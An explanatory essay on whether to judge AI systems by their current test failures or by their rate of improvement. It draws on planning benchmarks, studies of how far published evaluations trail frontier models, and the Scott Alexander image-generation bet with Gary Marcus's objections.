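# Judging AI Capability Claims by Current Limitations or by the Rate of Improvement

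## What does it mean to judge an AI by its limitations or by its rate of improvement?

People judge artificial intelligence (AI) systems in two main ways. They test what current systems can and cannot do, or they measure how fast successive systems have improved and ask where that leads. These methods often lead to different conclusions about the same technology. Most of the argument concerns large language models (LLMs), the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, which learn from enormous quantities of text to predict what comes next. Companies release new models every few weeks or months. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) points out that academic papers come out on a cycle of about a year. A finding about one model therefore often reaches readers after a newer model is released. People who agree about every test score can still disagree about how much this delay matters.

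### Three things that "LLMs can't plan" can mean

A limitation claim is a statement that an AI system, or AI in general, cannot do something or does it badly. A well-known example is "LLMs can't plan", from *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2024). Planning here has the technical sense of finding a sequence of actions that turns a starting state into a goal state. A limitation claim can be a test report (this model failed these problems on this date), a description of the state of the art (no AI can do this now), or a prediction (no AI will do this by some date, or ever).

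A test report requires only a measurement, and its results stay true however good later models become. Kambhampati and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-4 600 problems from Blocksworld, a puzzle about rearranging stacks of blocks, and it solved 210. When they disguised the names of the actions and objects, which makes no difference to a conventional planning program, GPT-4 solved 1 of 600.

Even a claim about a model's current limitations takes some care. A model can miss an item on a benchmark (a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule) because of ambiguous wording, an unlucky run or a fault in the software that reads its answers. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) therefore treats one failed item as "an observation rather than a diagnosis" and looks for a stable pattern over many similar items. Jo and Wilson (2025), in *Position: AI Evaluations Should be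 Grounded on a Theory of Capability*, add that a score never measures ability directly, because using it as evidence of ability assumes a theory of what being capable at the task means. A report also covers only the models the researchers ran, and LLMs already differed widely in 2024. On the same 600 Blocksworld problems, with the same kind of prompt, Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus solved 356 and Google's Gemini Pro solved 3.

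The claim that AI cannot plan *now* has to be tested on frontier models, the most capable ones publicly available at a given date, and they have to be set up well. The effort to get a model's best performance through prompting, tools or settings is called elicitation. The prompt alone can matter a good deal. GPT-4 Turbo solved 138 of the 600 Blocksworld problems when the prompt included a worked example and 241 when it did not, whereas Gemini Pro solved 68 with the example and 3 without it. The elicitation gap is the difference between a model's performance on a test and what it could do if better set up.

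Because of that gap, successes and failures carry unequal weight. A success shows that a model can do the task, so Barnett and Thiergart's *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) treats test results as a lower bound on ability. A failure does not rule out that another tester would have got more out of the same model. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) concludes, as is usual, that a "cannot" claim is only as strong as the effort to make the model succeed. The two kinds of result also call for different experiments. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) explains that measuring average performance takes a large sample, while the most a system can achieve may be clear from a few expensive attempts in which a person removes unrelated obstacles such as CAPTCHAs. Nobody tries every possible set-up, so "AI cannot do this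 now" always includes a judgement that the testers tried hard enough.

The judgment also depends on whether "the AI" means the model alone or the model with its scaffold, or harness, which is the software that gives it tools, memory, retries and a work loop. In 2024, Kambhampati and colleagues held that LLMs cannot plan by themselves but that a system containing one can. In the scaffold they proposed, the LLM generates a candidate plan, external programs check it and return criticisms, and the loop repeats. If the checkers are sound, any plan that comes out of the loop is valid.

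The claim that "LLMs can't plan" is out of date as a description of current models. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, generated 360 new tasks in eight domains and gave them to LLMs without any tools. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245, the best conventional planner solved 234, and OpenAI's older GPT-3.5 solved none. Gemini 3.1 Pro still solved 231 when every name was scrambled. This was not an exact rerun of the 2024 tests, because the problems and prompts differ. But the new problems are harder, with up to 477 blocks in Blocksworld compared with at most five in the older benchmark. A narrower claim about LLMs' limitations holds, since conventional planners still have a decisive lead when the task requires the shortest plan, and they need a tiny fraction of the computing power.

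Writers cause confusion when they report tests of particular models as a class-level claim, meaning a conclusion about "AI" or "language models" in general. Gringras and Salahshoor construct an example in which a clinical study tests GPT-4o mini, a lower-tier model, with no reasoning mode, tools or web search. The abstract states that LLMs fail at clinical diagnosis, a headline writer changes "LLMs" to "AI", and a doctor who reads the headline reasonably concludes that AI is no use for diagnosis. Gringras and Salahshoor stress that a conclusion based on a model far from the frontier can still be true. The doctor may be right, since a frontier model with good tools, which the study did not test, might also fail.

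No test of a present system can settle whether a limitation will last. A claim that it will last until a given date is a forecast that anyone can check when the date comes. Later systems could refute a claim that it will last forever, but they could not confirm it, so that claim needs an argument that some feature of this kind of system rules the ability out. Kambhampati and colleagues, for example, argued that an LLM cannot be doing principled reasoning on its own because it produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and takes the same time over each token however hard the question is.

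The computer scientist Nicholas Carlini answers this kind of argument in *My Thoughts on the Future of "AI"* (2025). He agrees that the computation per token is bounded, but writes that a model does not have to solve a problem in one token. It can write out intermediate steps, as the newer "reasoning" models do at length. The planning results fit his answer, since Gemini 3.1 Pro used many more reasoning tokens on the scrambled problems, sometimes up to its limit of 65,536. Kambhampati and colleagues anticipated this reply in a footnote, where they hold that step-by-step prompts or training data change the nature of the original prompt or training. That defence saves the argument but limits it to models that answer without intermediate steps, so a reader learns much less from it about AI in general.

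The AI pioneer Yann LeCun and the philosopher Jacob Browning made a broader argument of the same type in 2022, writing that a system that learns from language alone "will never approximate human intelligence". Melanie Mitchell, who studies AI and cognition at the Santa Fe Institute, quotes them in *Jagged Intelligence*, published in The Yale Review. Carlini's standard for such claims is demanding, comparable to the physics that explains why no hot air balloon will reach the moon. He finds no comparable law for LLMs, only a series of proposed limits, several of which models have since exceeded.

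### Level and rate of change

A test score is a level, a measure of how well a system does at one moment. The rate of improvement is how much measured performance changes per unit of time (some writers say "velocity"). Suppose that system A scores 60 out of 100 on a benchmark today and that its successive versions gain 1 point a month. System B scores 42 and gains 4 points a month. The gap of 18 points shrinks by 3 points a month, so B draws level after 6 months, when both score 66. In general, with levels $L$ and rates $r$, the time to the crossing is

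$$t = \frac{L_A - L_B}{r_B - r_A}.$$

A buyer with a three-month project should take A, while one whose project starts in a year should take B, provided that the rates hold. A persistence forecast, which assumes that scores will stay at their present level, puts A at 60 and B at 42 a year from now. A trend forecast, which assumes that the average past change will continue, puts A at 72 and B at 90. The trend forecast must fail within two years, though, because by then it gives B a score of 138 out of 100. The date when B catches up is also sensitive to the rates. If B actually gains 2 points a month, it needs 18 months to catch up instead of 6.

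Two measures come up often in this debate. The research organisation Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single score per model, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), on a scale where GPT-5 (August 2025) scores 150. Gringras and Salahshoor define the frontier model at any date as the public model with the highest ECI score. The evaluation organisation METR publishes time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by the time a skilled human needs, that it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. METR estimates it from the model's results on tasks of many lengths. *Interpreting the METR Time Horizons Post* puts GPT-2 (2019) at about two seconds and GPT-4 at about five minutes. GPT-4 still fails about half of five-minute tasks, so it is not dependable on them.

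Time horizons have tended to grow exponentially, so people state their rate of improvement as a doubling time. Suppose now that A has a horizon of 8 hours that doubles every 12 months, and B has a horizon of 1 hour that doubles every 4 months. B starts three doublings behind. Each month it gains a quarter of a doubling while A gains a twelfth, so the gap shrinks by a sixth of a doubling. B catches up after 18 months, when both have a horizon of about 23 hours. Until then, A can do longer tasks.

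### Which one to trust

The case for judging AI by its present limitations is that only existing systems can be tested. If someone answers every failure by promising a better version, no failure could ever count against their view. Mitchell adds that failures have persisted even in systems that win gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which still make mistakes on elementary-school problems or when someone rewords a question. She also points to past forecasts made with confidence. Herbert Simon predicted in 1965 that machines would do any work a man can do within twenty years. Geoffrey Hinton said in 2016 that neural networks would obviously do better than radiologists within five years, and ten years later there is a shortage of radiologists. Both forecasts were expert opinions rather than projections from measured data, so they are better evidence against trusting expert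 predictions than against extrapolating trends. Hinton's forecast was also about skill at a task, while the shortage is about employment. Mitchell would say this difference supports her argument, because benchmarks test tasks and a job involves more than a set of tasks.

In a debate with the AI-risk researcher Ajeya Cotra, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan argues that people who want governments to intervene should be able to name "some continuous measure we can observe" and tie it to the real world (Cotra and Narayanan, *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*). Otherwise, he says, their argument has the same structure as a call to prepare for aliens who might land tomorrow. He also thinks we cannot reason usefully about some futures. People in the 1760s, for example, might have thought usefully about an industrial society, but they could not have predicted electricity.

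The case for judging AI by its rate of improvement is that assessments of current systems go out of date. An assessment takes time to reach the people who use it, and they then act on it for years. If a newer model arrives first, a correct assessment of the old one misleads them. *The Dangers of Underclaiming* (Bowman, 2021) raised this problem early, in response to papers that cited the failures of old models as limits of current ones. Michael Dickens applies it to planning in *Don't Treat AI's Skillset as Static* (Philosophical Multicore, 2026). He distrusts multi-year projects that give AI the work it does well today and reserve the rest for people, because that division of labour is likely to be obsolete before the project ends. He notes that AI could not reliably do arithmetic in 2021 and now settles old mathematical conjectures, mostly by finding counterexamples. He thinks the simplest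 extrapolation is that AI will gain skills it now lacks, as well as getting better at the ones it has.

The Foundation for American Innovation's *Empiricists vs. Extrapolators* (2026) names the two camps and sides with the extrapolators, attributing repeated underestimates of AI to "exponential blindness". Its example is a preprint that interpreted METR's trend as an S-curve about to flatten, published the same day OpenAI and Anthropic released models that stayed on the trend. Those releases are good evidence that the trend had not flattened by February 2026, but weak evidence about later progress, since an S-curve looks like an exponential before it starts to flatten.

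Cotra worries about abilities that do damage as soon as they appear. She asks Narayanan to imagine that the first proper trial finds that AI can already talk high-school students through making smallpox. Anyone who had waited for that evidence would have no time left to prepare. Narayanan replies that testing should start early enough to show how close systems are getting, so that the response can be gradual, and he grants that sufficiently strong trial evidence could justify some form of pause. They disagree about whether dangerous abilities will arrive gradually enough to give warning. Their positions overlap, though, because calculating a rate of improvement requires the repeated measurements that Narayanan asks for. The remaining dispute is over whether to act on projections beyond what has been measured.

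A third group thinks that the choice depends on the question. Carlini separates "can not" from "currently do not" and is very uncertain about future progress. In March 2025 he wrote that he would not be surprised if models beat human experts at most economically useful cognitive work within three to five years, or if progress over the next five years were only ordinary. He is also unsure who bears the burden of proof. Someone who promises a machine that can do everything ought to show that it is possible, but once a trend has held across six orders of magnitude, perhaps the doubter should explain why it would stop. He advises people to write down in advance a specific thing they think LLMs will not do, and to change their minds if LLMs do it.

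In Second Thoughts' *AI is Racing Forward*, written soon after OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, Steve Newman compares AI to a speedboat crossing the Pacific to separate its speed from the distance it has to travel. In the invented example, B's gain of 4 points a month can be used to predict an arrival date only if we know how many points B still needs. Newman argues that benchmarks can't measure that distance because they leave out tasks that AI systems are not yet eligible to attempt, such as managing a room full of third-graders.

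Erdil (2025), in *What AI can currently do is not the story*, often finds extrapolation the more reliable guide for tasks where systems already have some minimal competence. Where they have none, there is no trend to extrapolate. The planning scores support this. GPT-3.5 solved 0 of the 360 tasks, GPT-4.1 solved 20 and GPT-5 solved 205, and a straight line through the first two scores would not have predicted the third. For forecasts beyond a few years, Erdil reasons from how hard a task is rather than from current abilities or the current rate of improvement, using the computation and data that a human brain needs for the task as a guide. This method allows for surprises but is imprecise. His rough floor of 10% for the probability of human-level AI by 2030 comes from treating the computation needed to discover the right algorithms as equally likely to fall anywhere across fifteen or more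 orders of magnitude.

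## How quickly do published findings about AI go out of date?

The case for judging AI by its rate of improvement rests partly on the claim that findings about particular models go out of date while people still rely on them. Researchers have measured how old the models in published studies are, how far those models trail the frontier, and how long scientists keep using each one. Far fewer have repeated an old test on a newer model, which is the only way to settle whether a finding still holds.

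### Old failures cited as current ones

Bowman works in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of computer science that deals with human language. He first posted his paper on "underclaiming" in October 2021, about a year before ChatGPT came out. He uses the word for statements that make the best available systems look less capable than they are. His main example starts with a 2017 experiment in which Jia and Liang used a simple algorithm to add material to examples from SQuAD, a benchmark that asks systems questions about short passages. The additions fooled many of the best systems of the day but not human readers.

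Those systems had learned the task from scratch. Researchers soon moved to pretraining, where a model first learns from a large body of general text, but papers kept citing the 2017 experiment, often without mentioning which models it had tested. Linzen (2020), an award-winning paper, cited it to support a statement about "current deep learning systems". Bowman found similar statements in 2020 papers by Xu and colleagues and by Zhang and colleagues.

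Bowman thinks a milder version of the problem is much more common. He took a random sample of ten papers on pretrained models from the analysis track of a 2021 NLP conference. None studied a model released after the summer of 2019, and five studied only BERT, released in 2018. The median delay between a model's release and the paper about it was nearly three years, and a similar check of another conference later that year found a median of two years. Bowman grants that good analysis takes time and that researchers may stay with an old model to reproduce a known effect. The trouble comes when a literature review presents the successes of the newest systems alongside the failures of older ones.

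Some underclaiming comes from misapplying an argument, regardless of its age. Bender and Koller (2020) argued that a system trained only on text cannot learn meaning, defined as a relation between language and the world outside it. Bowman accepts this under that definition, but he objects to later papers that cite the argument as evidence of how badly particular models would do on language tasks, which it does not address.

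Bowman believes that understating what AI systems can do is more harmful than ordinary inaccuracy. Many deployed systems are biased, and a researcher who worries about that may be tempted to stress how poorly they work. A company that can see its system works well enough for its purposes then has little reason to trust the researcher about anything else, including the bias. Understatement also leaves people unprepared for more capable systems, because they start planning from a wrong picture of the present ones. Bowman argues that both harms are plausible but does not cite documented cases.

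Bowman's diagnosis is that researchers understate in order to fight hype, but a good objection is that academics do the same in fields with no hype to fight. A new method looks better beside a weak predecessor, and a paper needs an unsolved problem to solve. Other authors copy the citation that everyone uses. For instance, Zhang and colleagues can hardly have been trying to deflate hype when they cited the 2017 failures, since they were presenting a new method as the remedy. In an online discussion of the paper, Bowman agreed that his framing was "a little bit too charitable" to some authors, and explained that a fuller account of their motives would have needed much more space. The motive matters because authors who understate rival systems to get published will keep doing so after the hype has passed.

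### How far published tests trail the frontier

Bowman's evidence was a set of citations and a sample of ten papers, while Gringras and Salahshoor tried to measure the problem across whole fields. They searched OpenAlex, an open index of scholarly work, for papers dated from January 2022 to April 2026 that matched terms such as "LLM" and "ChatGPT", and found 112,303 candidates. They then used a language model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, to screen the titles and abstracts, and kept the 18,574 papers that tested at least one named LLM on an applied task and reported a numerical result. Of the five named fields (medicine, law, coding, education and scientific reasoning), medicine had the most papers.

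Each paper's gap is the frontier model's ECI score at the time of the test minus the highest ECI score among the models the paper tested. The median gap across the 12,668 papers for which this could be calculated was 10.45 points. For comparison, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5 are 7.9 points apart. About 17% of the papers tested the frontier model itself, while a quarter had a gap of more than 16.7 points. The median gap varied by field, from 3.09 points in scientific reasoning to 12.63 in education.

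The gap grew by 4.07 points with each later year of publication. The frontier rose by about 12.5 points a year over the same period, so the models in papers must have gained roughly 8 points a year, about two-thirds as much. Papers that tested only very old models also raise the figures. In 810 of the 8,775 papers from 2025, the best model tested was GPT-3.5 or something earlier. Many of those papers named only "ChatGPT", which Gringras and Salahshoor counted as a 2023 version of GPT-3.5. When they instead chose the likely version from the paper's date, the overall median fell to 9.01.

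A model can trail the frontier because it is old or because it was never its maker's best. Gringras and Salahshoor call the first temporal lag, as when someone tests GPT-4 in 2025. The second, tier lag, occurs when researchers test a model even though a stronger one from the same family, released within 90 days of it, is already available. Someone who tested GPT-4o mini when GPT-4o was available had a tier lag, even if the smaller model was brand new.

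They found a qualifying stronger sibling for 4,014 papers, with a median shortfall of 12.63 points. That median deserves little weight. Only papers with a higher-scoring sibling could enter the sample, so every shortfall had to be positive. Also, 2,588 of the papers pair GPT-3.5 Turbo with GPT-4, whose recorded dates are exactly 90 days apart. OpenAI's own release date for GPT-4 makes the gap 91 days, and with that correction the pairing no longer qualifies and the median drops to 8.54. On a rival capability index from Artificial Analysis, the median is zero.

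Gringras and Salahshoor also estimated that 52.5% of abstracts drew conclusions about "AI" or "LLMs" in general rather than the models tested. They used a language model to label the abstracts and corrected for its errors using 231 papers that two people had labelled by hand. The estimate is 50.2% using only one coder's labels and 58.6% using only the other's. The odds that an abstract made such a general claim rose by 23% with each publication year.

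Few papers combine all the faults. In the four fields other than coding, 8.9% of the papers that Gringras and Salahshoor could classify tested a model at least 12 points behind the frontier, fell short on elicitation or on reporting it, and drew a class-level conclusion without comparing the model with people. (They also sketch how much measured ability such faults might remove together, but only as an illustration.)

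The dates are the weakest part of the audit. Of the papers whose full text Gringras and Salahshoor could process, only 18.4% give a test date. For the others, they assumed that testing happened 180 days before publication. The median gap is 3.83 points if they assume a year instead, and 14.84 if they assume no delay. In the 746 papers that give a test date and have a usable score, the median is 3.52, about a third of the headline figure. The teams behind those papers may have been unusually careful about choosing models as well as reporting dates. Or the 180-day assumption may place the other tests too late, which inflates the gap because frontier models kept improving in the meantime. The data cannot distinguish between these explanations. The gap stayed positive and kept growing under every assumption they tried, so the evidence that it exists is much stronger than the evidence for its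 size.

Readers, however, care more about the frontier on the day they read a paper than on the day of the test. Assuming no delay effectively means comparing most of the tested models with the frontier on publication day. The more relevant number for someone who reads a paper when it comes out is therefore 14.84, and the gap between the tested models and the frontier keeps growing for as long as people cite the paper.

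Gringras and Salahshoor also tested whether papers with negative conclusions about AI used models further behind the frontier than papers with positive conclusions, which could happen if people who want to show that AI fails tend to choose weak models. They registered this hypothesis (H6), which they called valence asymmetry, before the analysis, and the data did not confirm it. After adjustment for field, year and journal, the models in negative papers were 0.29 points closer to the frontier than those in positive papers, and the 95% confidence interval (0.79 closer to 0.20 further away) includes no difference. The labels for positive and negative conclusions were less accurate than planned, so the study may have missed a small asymmetry.

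After the same delay, a negative finding about AI is more likely to mislead than a positive one. Newer models can usually do what an older model could, so a positive finding understates what AI can do but usually still holds. But a newer model may succeed where an older one failed, and the negative finding is then wrong about current AI.

The audit cannot show whether that has happened in any particular case. Gringras and Salahshoor acknowledge this, writing that "distance from the frontier is not distance from truth." They repeated none of the evaluations and leave that to future work.

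### How old the models are, and how long scientists use them

Iacono (2026), in *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence*, measured the delay in days instead of ECI points. For 40 studies that appeared between July 2025 and July 2026, Iacono counted the days from the release of the newest model in each study to the study's appearance. The median was 281 days overall, 395 for the 25 journal articles, and 56 for the 14 preprints (papers posted online before peer review). In 35 of the 40 studies, at least one of the tested model families already had a public successor.

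Iacono chose the 40 studies for variety, with help from a language model in finding them, and no second person checked the coding. The medians describe only those studies, not the whole literature. Fast publication doesn't guarantee that a study tested recent models. The newest models tested in three preprints posted on the same day in July 2026 were 455 to 722 days old. Iacono's method can also understate how dated a study is, because it counts from the newest model in each one even if most of the analysis concerned older models.

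Medicine offers a much larger sample. In *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research*, Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and Loucif (2026) gathered 11,628 records from PubMed, the main index of biomedical papers, covering January 2023 to June 2026. By searching titles and abstracts for model names, they could calculate, for 5,775 records, the lag between the latest release of the newest model family a study names and the study's publication. The mean lag grew from 1.33 quarters (about four months) at the start of 2023 to 6.08 quarters (about eighteen months) in the second quarter of 2026.

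Some of that growth is automatic. A model family that gets no more releases ages by one quarter every quarter, so the lag would rise even if researchers never changed their habits. Bin Tareaf and colleagues therefore worked out what would have happened if studies had kept the 2023 mix of families. The mean lag would have grown by 0.753 quarters per quarter and reached 10.92 quarters by mid-2026. It actually grew by 0.329, so the move to newer models offset

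$$1 - \frac{0.329}{0.753} \approx 56\%$$

of the drift. Medical researchers are switching to newer models, at a little over half the speed they would need to keep the lag constant.

Randomised controlled trials, which assign participants to treatments by chance and count as medicine's strongest evidence, tested the oldest models of any empirical design. The median trial tested a model released 21 months before publication, compared with three months for the median preprint. Bin Tareaf and colleagues attribute this gap to the choice of model, not to the time trials take to run. In their data, 62% of trials tested a family with no releases since the end of 2023, mostly older systems such as GPT-3.5, compared with 16% of preprints. Among studies that named a family still in development, trials were no further behind than other designs, with a difference of 0.02 quarters. They conclude that trials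 can be up to date if researchers pick current models.

This conclusion goes further than the evidence. The comparison among current families includes only 22 trials. More seriously, the measure matches any study that names GPT-4 to the latest GPT-4 release before publication, even if the researchers used an older version. A slow trial that began with an early GPT-4 would look nearly as current as a quick preprint, so the comparison could hardly detect the effect of slow research. Slow trials are also more likely to end up in the discontinued group, since a family that was current when a trial began may have stopped receiving releases by the time its results are published. Bin Tareaf and colleagues accept that some effect of duration may remain. The results fit a mixture of slow research and poor choice of model, in unknown proportions.

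Language models also stay in scientific use for less time than they once did. *The Shrinking Lifespan of LLMs in Science* (Trišović, 2026) tracked 62 language models through 108,514 papers that cited them between 2019 and 2025. A language model classed 22,504 of these papers as having used a cited model to produce a result, rather than only mentioning it. For each of the 62 models, Trišović fitted a curve to the yearly number of papers using it, and from this estimated the time from release to peak use and the lifespan, defined as the period during which use stayed above half its peak.

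Use of an AI model rises after release, peaks and then falls, and this cycle is getting shorter. Models released in 2019 reached peak use after 4.0 years on average, and those released in 2023 after 1.5 years. Each later release year was associated with a 27% shorter time to peak and a 23% shorter lifespan. Release year predicted both far better than a model's size, design or openness did.

The shortest periods need some caution because the data end in 2025. A model from 2023 could only show a peak in its first two or three years, and Trišović had to leave out models whose use was still rising, which favours short lives among recent models. When Trišović repeated the analysis with stricter minimum ages for inclusion, the effect weakened only modestly. The shortening is probably real, though its exact pace is less certain than the percentages suggest.

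Scientists can abandon old models faster and yet lag further behind if new models arrive faster still. The medical figures fit this pattern, with researchers moving to newer families while the average study falls further behind. Trišović also counts scientists who use a model as a tool, and they may change models at a different speed from those who test one.

### What changes when someone repeats the test

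If a study tested an old model, its finding may be outdated, but only rerunning the same test on a newer model can show that it is. One of the few limitation claims with a clear record of such reruns comes from the experiment that Bowman complained about. Zhou and colleagues (2020) ran newer models on the altered SQuAD questions, and Bowman compares their results with those of the best system from 2017. The results are F1 scores out of 100, which measure how well a system's answer matches the correct one.

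| Questions | ReasoNet ensemble (2017) | BERT-Base (2018) | XLNet-Base (2019) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 81 | 87 | 89 |
| Altered, version 1 | 39 | 64 | 69 |
| Altered, version 2 | 50 | 72 | 77 |

Between 2017 and 2019, the shortfall from a perfect score on the altered questions fell by about half, from 61 points to 31 on the first version and from 50 to 23 on the second. But the alterations still lowered the 2019 model's scores by 20 and 12 points compared with the original questions. A reader in 2020 who took the 2017 scores as current would have been far too pessimistic, although newer models had not solved the problem. Bowman knew of no results on these questions from the best models then available, so his claim that the old failures no longer described current systems was an extrapolation, although a reasonable one.

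Sometimes a newer model completely overturns a finding. BERT did slightly worse than chance on a set of Winograd schemas, puzzles in which a system has to use common sense to work out what a pronoun refers to. DeBERTa, a newer model with nearly the same design, scored 96%. Researchers who were still analysing BERT in 2021 could have run most of their tests on DeBERTa with little extra work, and Bowman calls this a missed opportunity. The planning results changed only partly, although they did not come from an exact rerun. LLMs caught up with conventional planners at producing valid plans but not at finding the shortest ones.

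Reruns of this kind are rare. Only 3 of the 40 studies in Iacono's collection clearly repeated part of their evaluation on a successor model, and one more added a newer model late as a check. One reason, Bowman writes in a footnote, is that researchers deliberately repeat successes from one generation of models to the next because each new system has to match the old one's achievements, but no one has the same incentive to repeat a failure. Published findings about what AI cannot do are therefore updated more slowly than findings about what it can do.

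Iacono lists several cases where AI companies published scores for old and new models on the same benchmark. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, GPT-4o scored 33.2% and GPT-5 scored 74.9%. Even the step from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 added 15.1 points on OSWorld 2.0, which tests whether a model can operate a computer. These gains make it plausible that a finding that AI cannot do a task will be out of date after the next release. But prompts, tools and scaffolds changed along with the models, and the companies chose what to report, so these comparisons are not clean reruns.

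Even an independent rerun can mislead, because a newer model may score higher without being more capable. Old test questions may have entered its training data. Gringras and Salahshoor cite an audit by Balloccu and colleagues (2024), who found that in a single year researchers had exposed about 4.7 million benchmark samples to the models they tested. Scores can also rise on tests built to defeat one particular model. If question writers keep only the questions that model gets wrong, it scores zero by design, whatever its general ability, and a newer model built differently will do better even if it is no more capable.

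Papers also often omit the details needed for a clean comparison. Only 7 of Iacono's 40 studies identified the exact version of a model. In the medical literature that Bin Tareaf and colleagues examined, half of the randomised trials that named a model gave no version or equivalent detail in the title or abstract. Gringras and Salahshoor found that 21.2% of papers on models with a reasoning mode reported anywhere in the full text whether it was on. Without these details, someone can still test a new model on the old questions, but if the score changes, they will not know how much of the change comes from the model and how much from the way they ran it.

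## What became of the limitations that critics named?

Researchers rarely repeat an old test on a newer model, but when a well-known critic publishes questions that a model gets wrong, someone usually tries them on the next model and posts the result. The fullest record of such retests comes from a bet about pictures.

### A bet on five pictures

In June 2022 DALL-E 2, OpenAI's image generator, could draw almost any object but often got the relations between objects wrong. When the blogger Scott Alexander asked for a red sphere on a blue cube with a yellow pyramid to the right, he got most of the right elements in the wrong arrangement. Linguists call the missing skill compositionality, the ability to understand or build a whole from its parts and their relations. Alexander expected the problem to go away with "a few months of future research". A commenter named Vitor thought that image models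 failed because they had no internal model of the world, and that truly fixing this would require solving AI as a whole.

They bet $100, and Alexander sets out the terms in Astral Codex Ten's *Now I Really Won That AI Bet*. On June 1, 2025 they would give five prompts to the best image model they could get access to, with Alexander choosing which. The prompts asked for:

- a stained-glass woman in a library, with a raven on her shoulder and a key in the raven's mouth
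- an oil painting of a man in a factory looking at a cat in a top hat
- a child crossing a desert on a llama with a bell on its tail
- an astronaut holding a fox that wears lipstick
- a farmer in a cathedral holding a red basketball, in pixel art

The model would get ten tries at each prompt. Alexander would win if, on at least three prompts, one of the ten images was correct in every detail. The writer Gwern would settle any dispute.

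This rule is more generous than it looks. Suppose a model draws any one image of a scene correctly with probability $p$, and that its tries are independent. It passes the prompt with probability

$$1-(1-p)^{10},$$

which reaches one half when $p$ is about 0.067. A model with an even chance on each of five prompts also has an even chance of passing three or more. So a model that got each scene right only once in fifteen tries would have won the bet half the time.

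Three months later, in Astral Codex Ten's *I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months*, Alexander claimed to have won the bet. He gave Google's Imagen 3 out of 5, Google's Parti 2, and DALL-E 2 and Stable Diffusion 0 each. Parti drew a third scene correctly, but on its eleventh image, one past the limit of ten. Imagen refused to draw people, so Alexander allowed robots instead.

Many readers thought Alexander had graded Imagen too kindly. Edwin Chen of Surge AI, a company that employs people to label data and judge AI output, had his staff test the pictures, first by hiding the prompts and asking people to guess them. Nobody who saw the astronaut mentioned lipstick, nobody said the bell was on the llama's tail, and nobody guessed that the robot with the ball was a farmer in a cathedral. This was a good check because people who know the prompt tend to see what it asks for. Ten raters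 then compared the pictures with their prompts. Nine accepted the best cat, five accepted the best llama and none accepted the farmer. Alexander withdrew his claim, and the bet stayed open.

| Date | Model | Judge | Prompts passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | DALL-E 2 | Alexander | 0 of 5 |
| September 2022 | Imagen | Alexander | 3 of 5 |
| September 2022 | Imagen | Surge AI's raters | 1 of 5 |
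| January 2024 | DALL-E 3 | Chen and his team | 2 of 5 |
| December 2024 | Imagen 3 | Alexander | 3 of 5 |
| June 2025 | GPT-4o | Alexander, with Gwern agreeing | 5 of 5 |

GPT-4o drew all five scenes correctly on the first try. That is much stronger evidence than the bet required, since a model has to be right about 87% of the time to have an even chance of five first-try successes in a row. Gwern had to be a little lenient about the basketball, accepting it as red because the whole picture had a yellow tint.

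Alexander won, but the problem he had expected to last a few months took between two and a half and three years to solve. Prediction market users were also too optimistic about the speed, putting a 62% probability on Chen awarding him the win by the end of 2023. Vitor's error was more serious, since GPT-4o passed the test and hardly anyone would say that AI as a whole had been solved.

### Marcus's reply

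Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and probably the best-known critic of LLMs, objected both times Alexander claimed to have won. After the first, he argued in *Did GoogleAI Just Snooker One of Silicon Valley’s Sharpest Minds?* (Marcus, 2022) that five prompts were too few, that allowing ten tries at each biased the test in the model's favor, and that picking the best of several models made a fluke more likely. He was right about the ten tries, but he also compared 3 out of 5 to a run of coin flips, which is a weak comparison because the chance of drawing a llama with a bell on its tail by luck is far below half.

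Marcus preferred Winoground, a 1,600-item benchmark on which a system has to match pictures with captions that use the same words in a different order, such as "plants surrounding a lightbulb" and "a lightbulb surrounding plants". People scored about 90%, and none of the models its creators tested did much better than chance. Google had not replied to their offer to help run Imagen on it. Alexander conceded that Marcus had made some sensible points about small samples, but stood by his claim that the pictures were "some evidence" that ordinary progress would be enough.

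In *Scott Alexander's Misleading Victory Lap*, Marcus accepted that Alexander had won the bet on the agreed terms but rejected the larger conclusion that AI had mastered compositionality. He argued that developers can fix any known problem by training a model on many examples of it, without giving the model a general skill. The five prompts had also been public for three years and could have ended up in the training data.

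He then gave GPT-4o a new prompt, which asked for five characters side by side on a stage. Three had unusual bodies (a one-armed person, a five-legged dog and a three-headed bear), and the other two were a doctor holding a bicycle that had no wheels and a child with a donkey in its arms. GPT-4o failed four times in a row. In the first picture, the person had two arms, the bear had two heads and the bicycle had one wheel.

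Memorised prompts can't fully explain GPT-4o's earlier success, because it also handled new scenes. Marcus asked for a scientist in a nightclub with a red basketball balanced on a blue frisbee, and got a correct picture. A commenter on Astral Codex Ten altered two of Marcus's examples from 2022, and ChatGPT correctly drew a stack of coloured blocks in the right order and a horse riding a cowboy. The same commenter got many errors on a newer Marcus prompt for a woman writing with her left hand and wearing a watch that showed 3:20.

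Most of the prompts that failed ask for things that photographs seldom show. People usually have two arms, dogs have four legs and watches in advertisements usually show about ten past ten. To draw these scenes, a model has to depart from what was most common in its training images. That is a different skill from keeping track of whether the astronaut or the fox is wearing the lipstick. By June 2025, GPT-4o had largely acquired the second skill but was still poor at the first. Marcus counts both as compositionality, so by his definition the limitation remained.

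Image models have since improved unevenly at drawing unusual objects. *Rerunning experiments on text to image generation with unusual object/body part specifications* (2025) reports a July 2025 test of GPT-4o on some older prompts. The model correctly drew a violin with strings but no bridge, which ChatGPT had got wrong in all three attempts in November 2024. It still failed on a prompt for a coffee cup with many holes, which Marcus had published in September 2022, because it drew the cup full of coffee. When the testers objected, ChatGPT explained in words why such a cup would leak.

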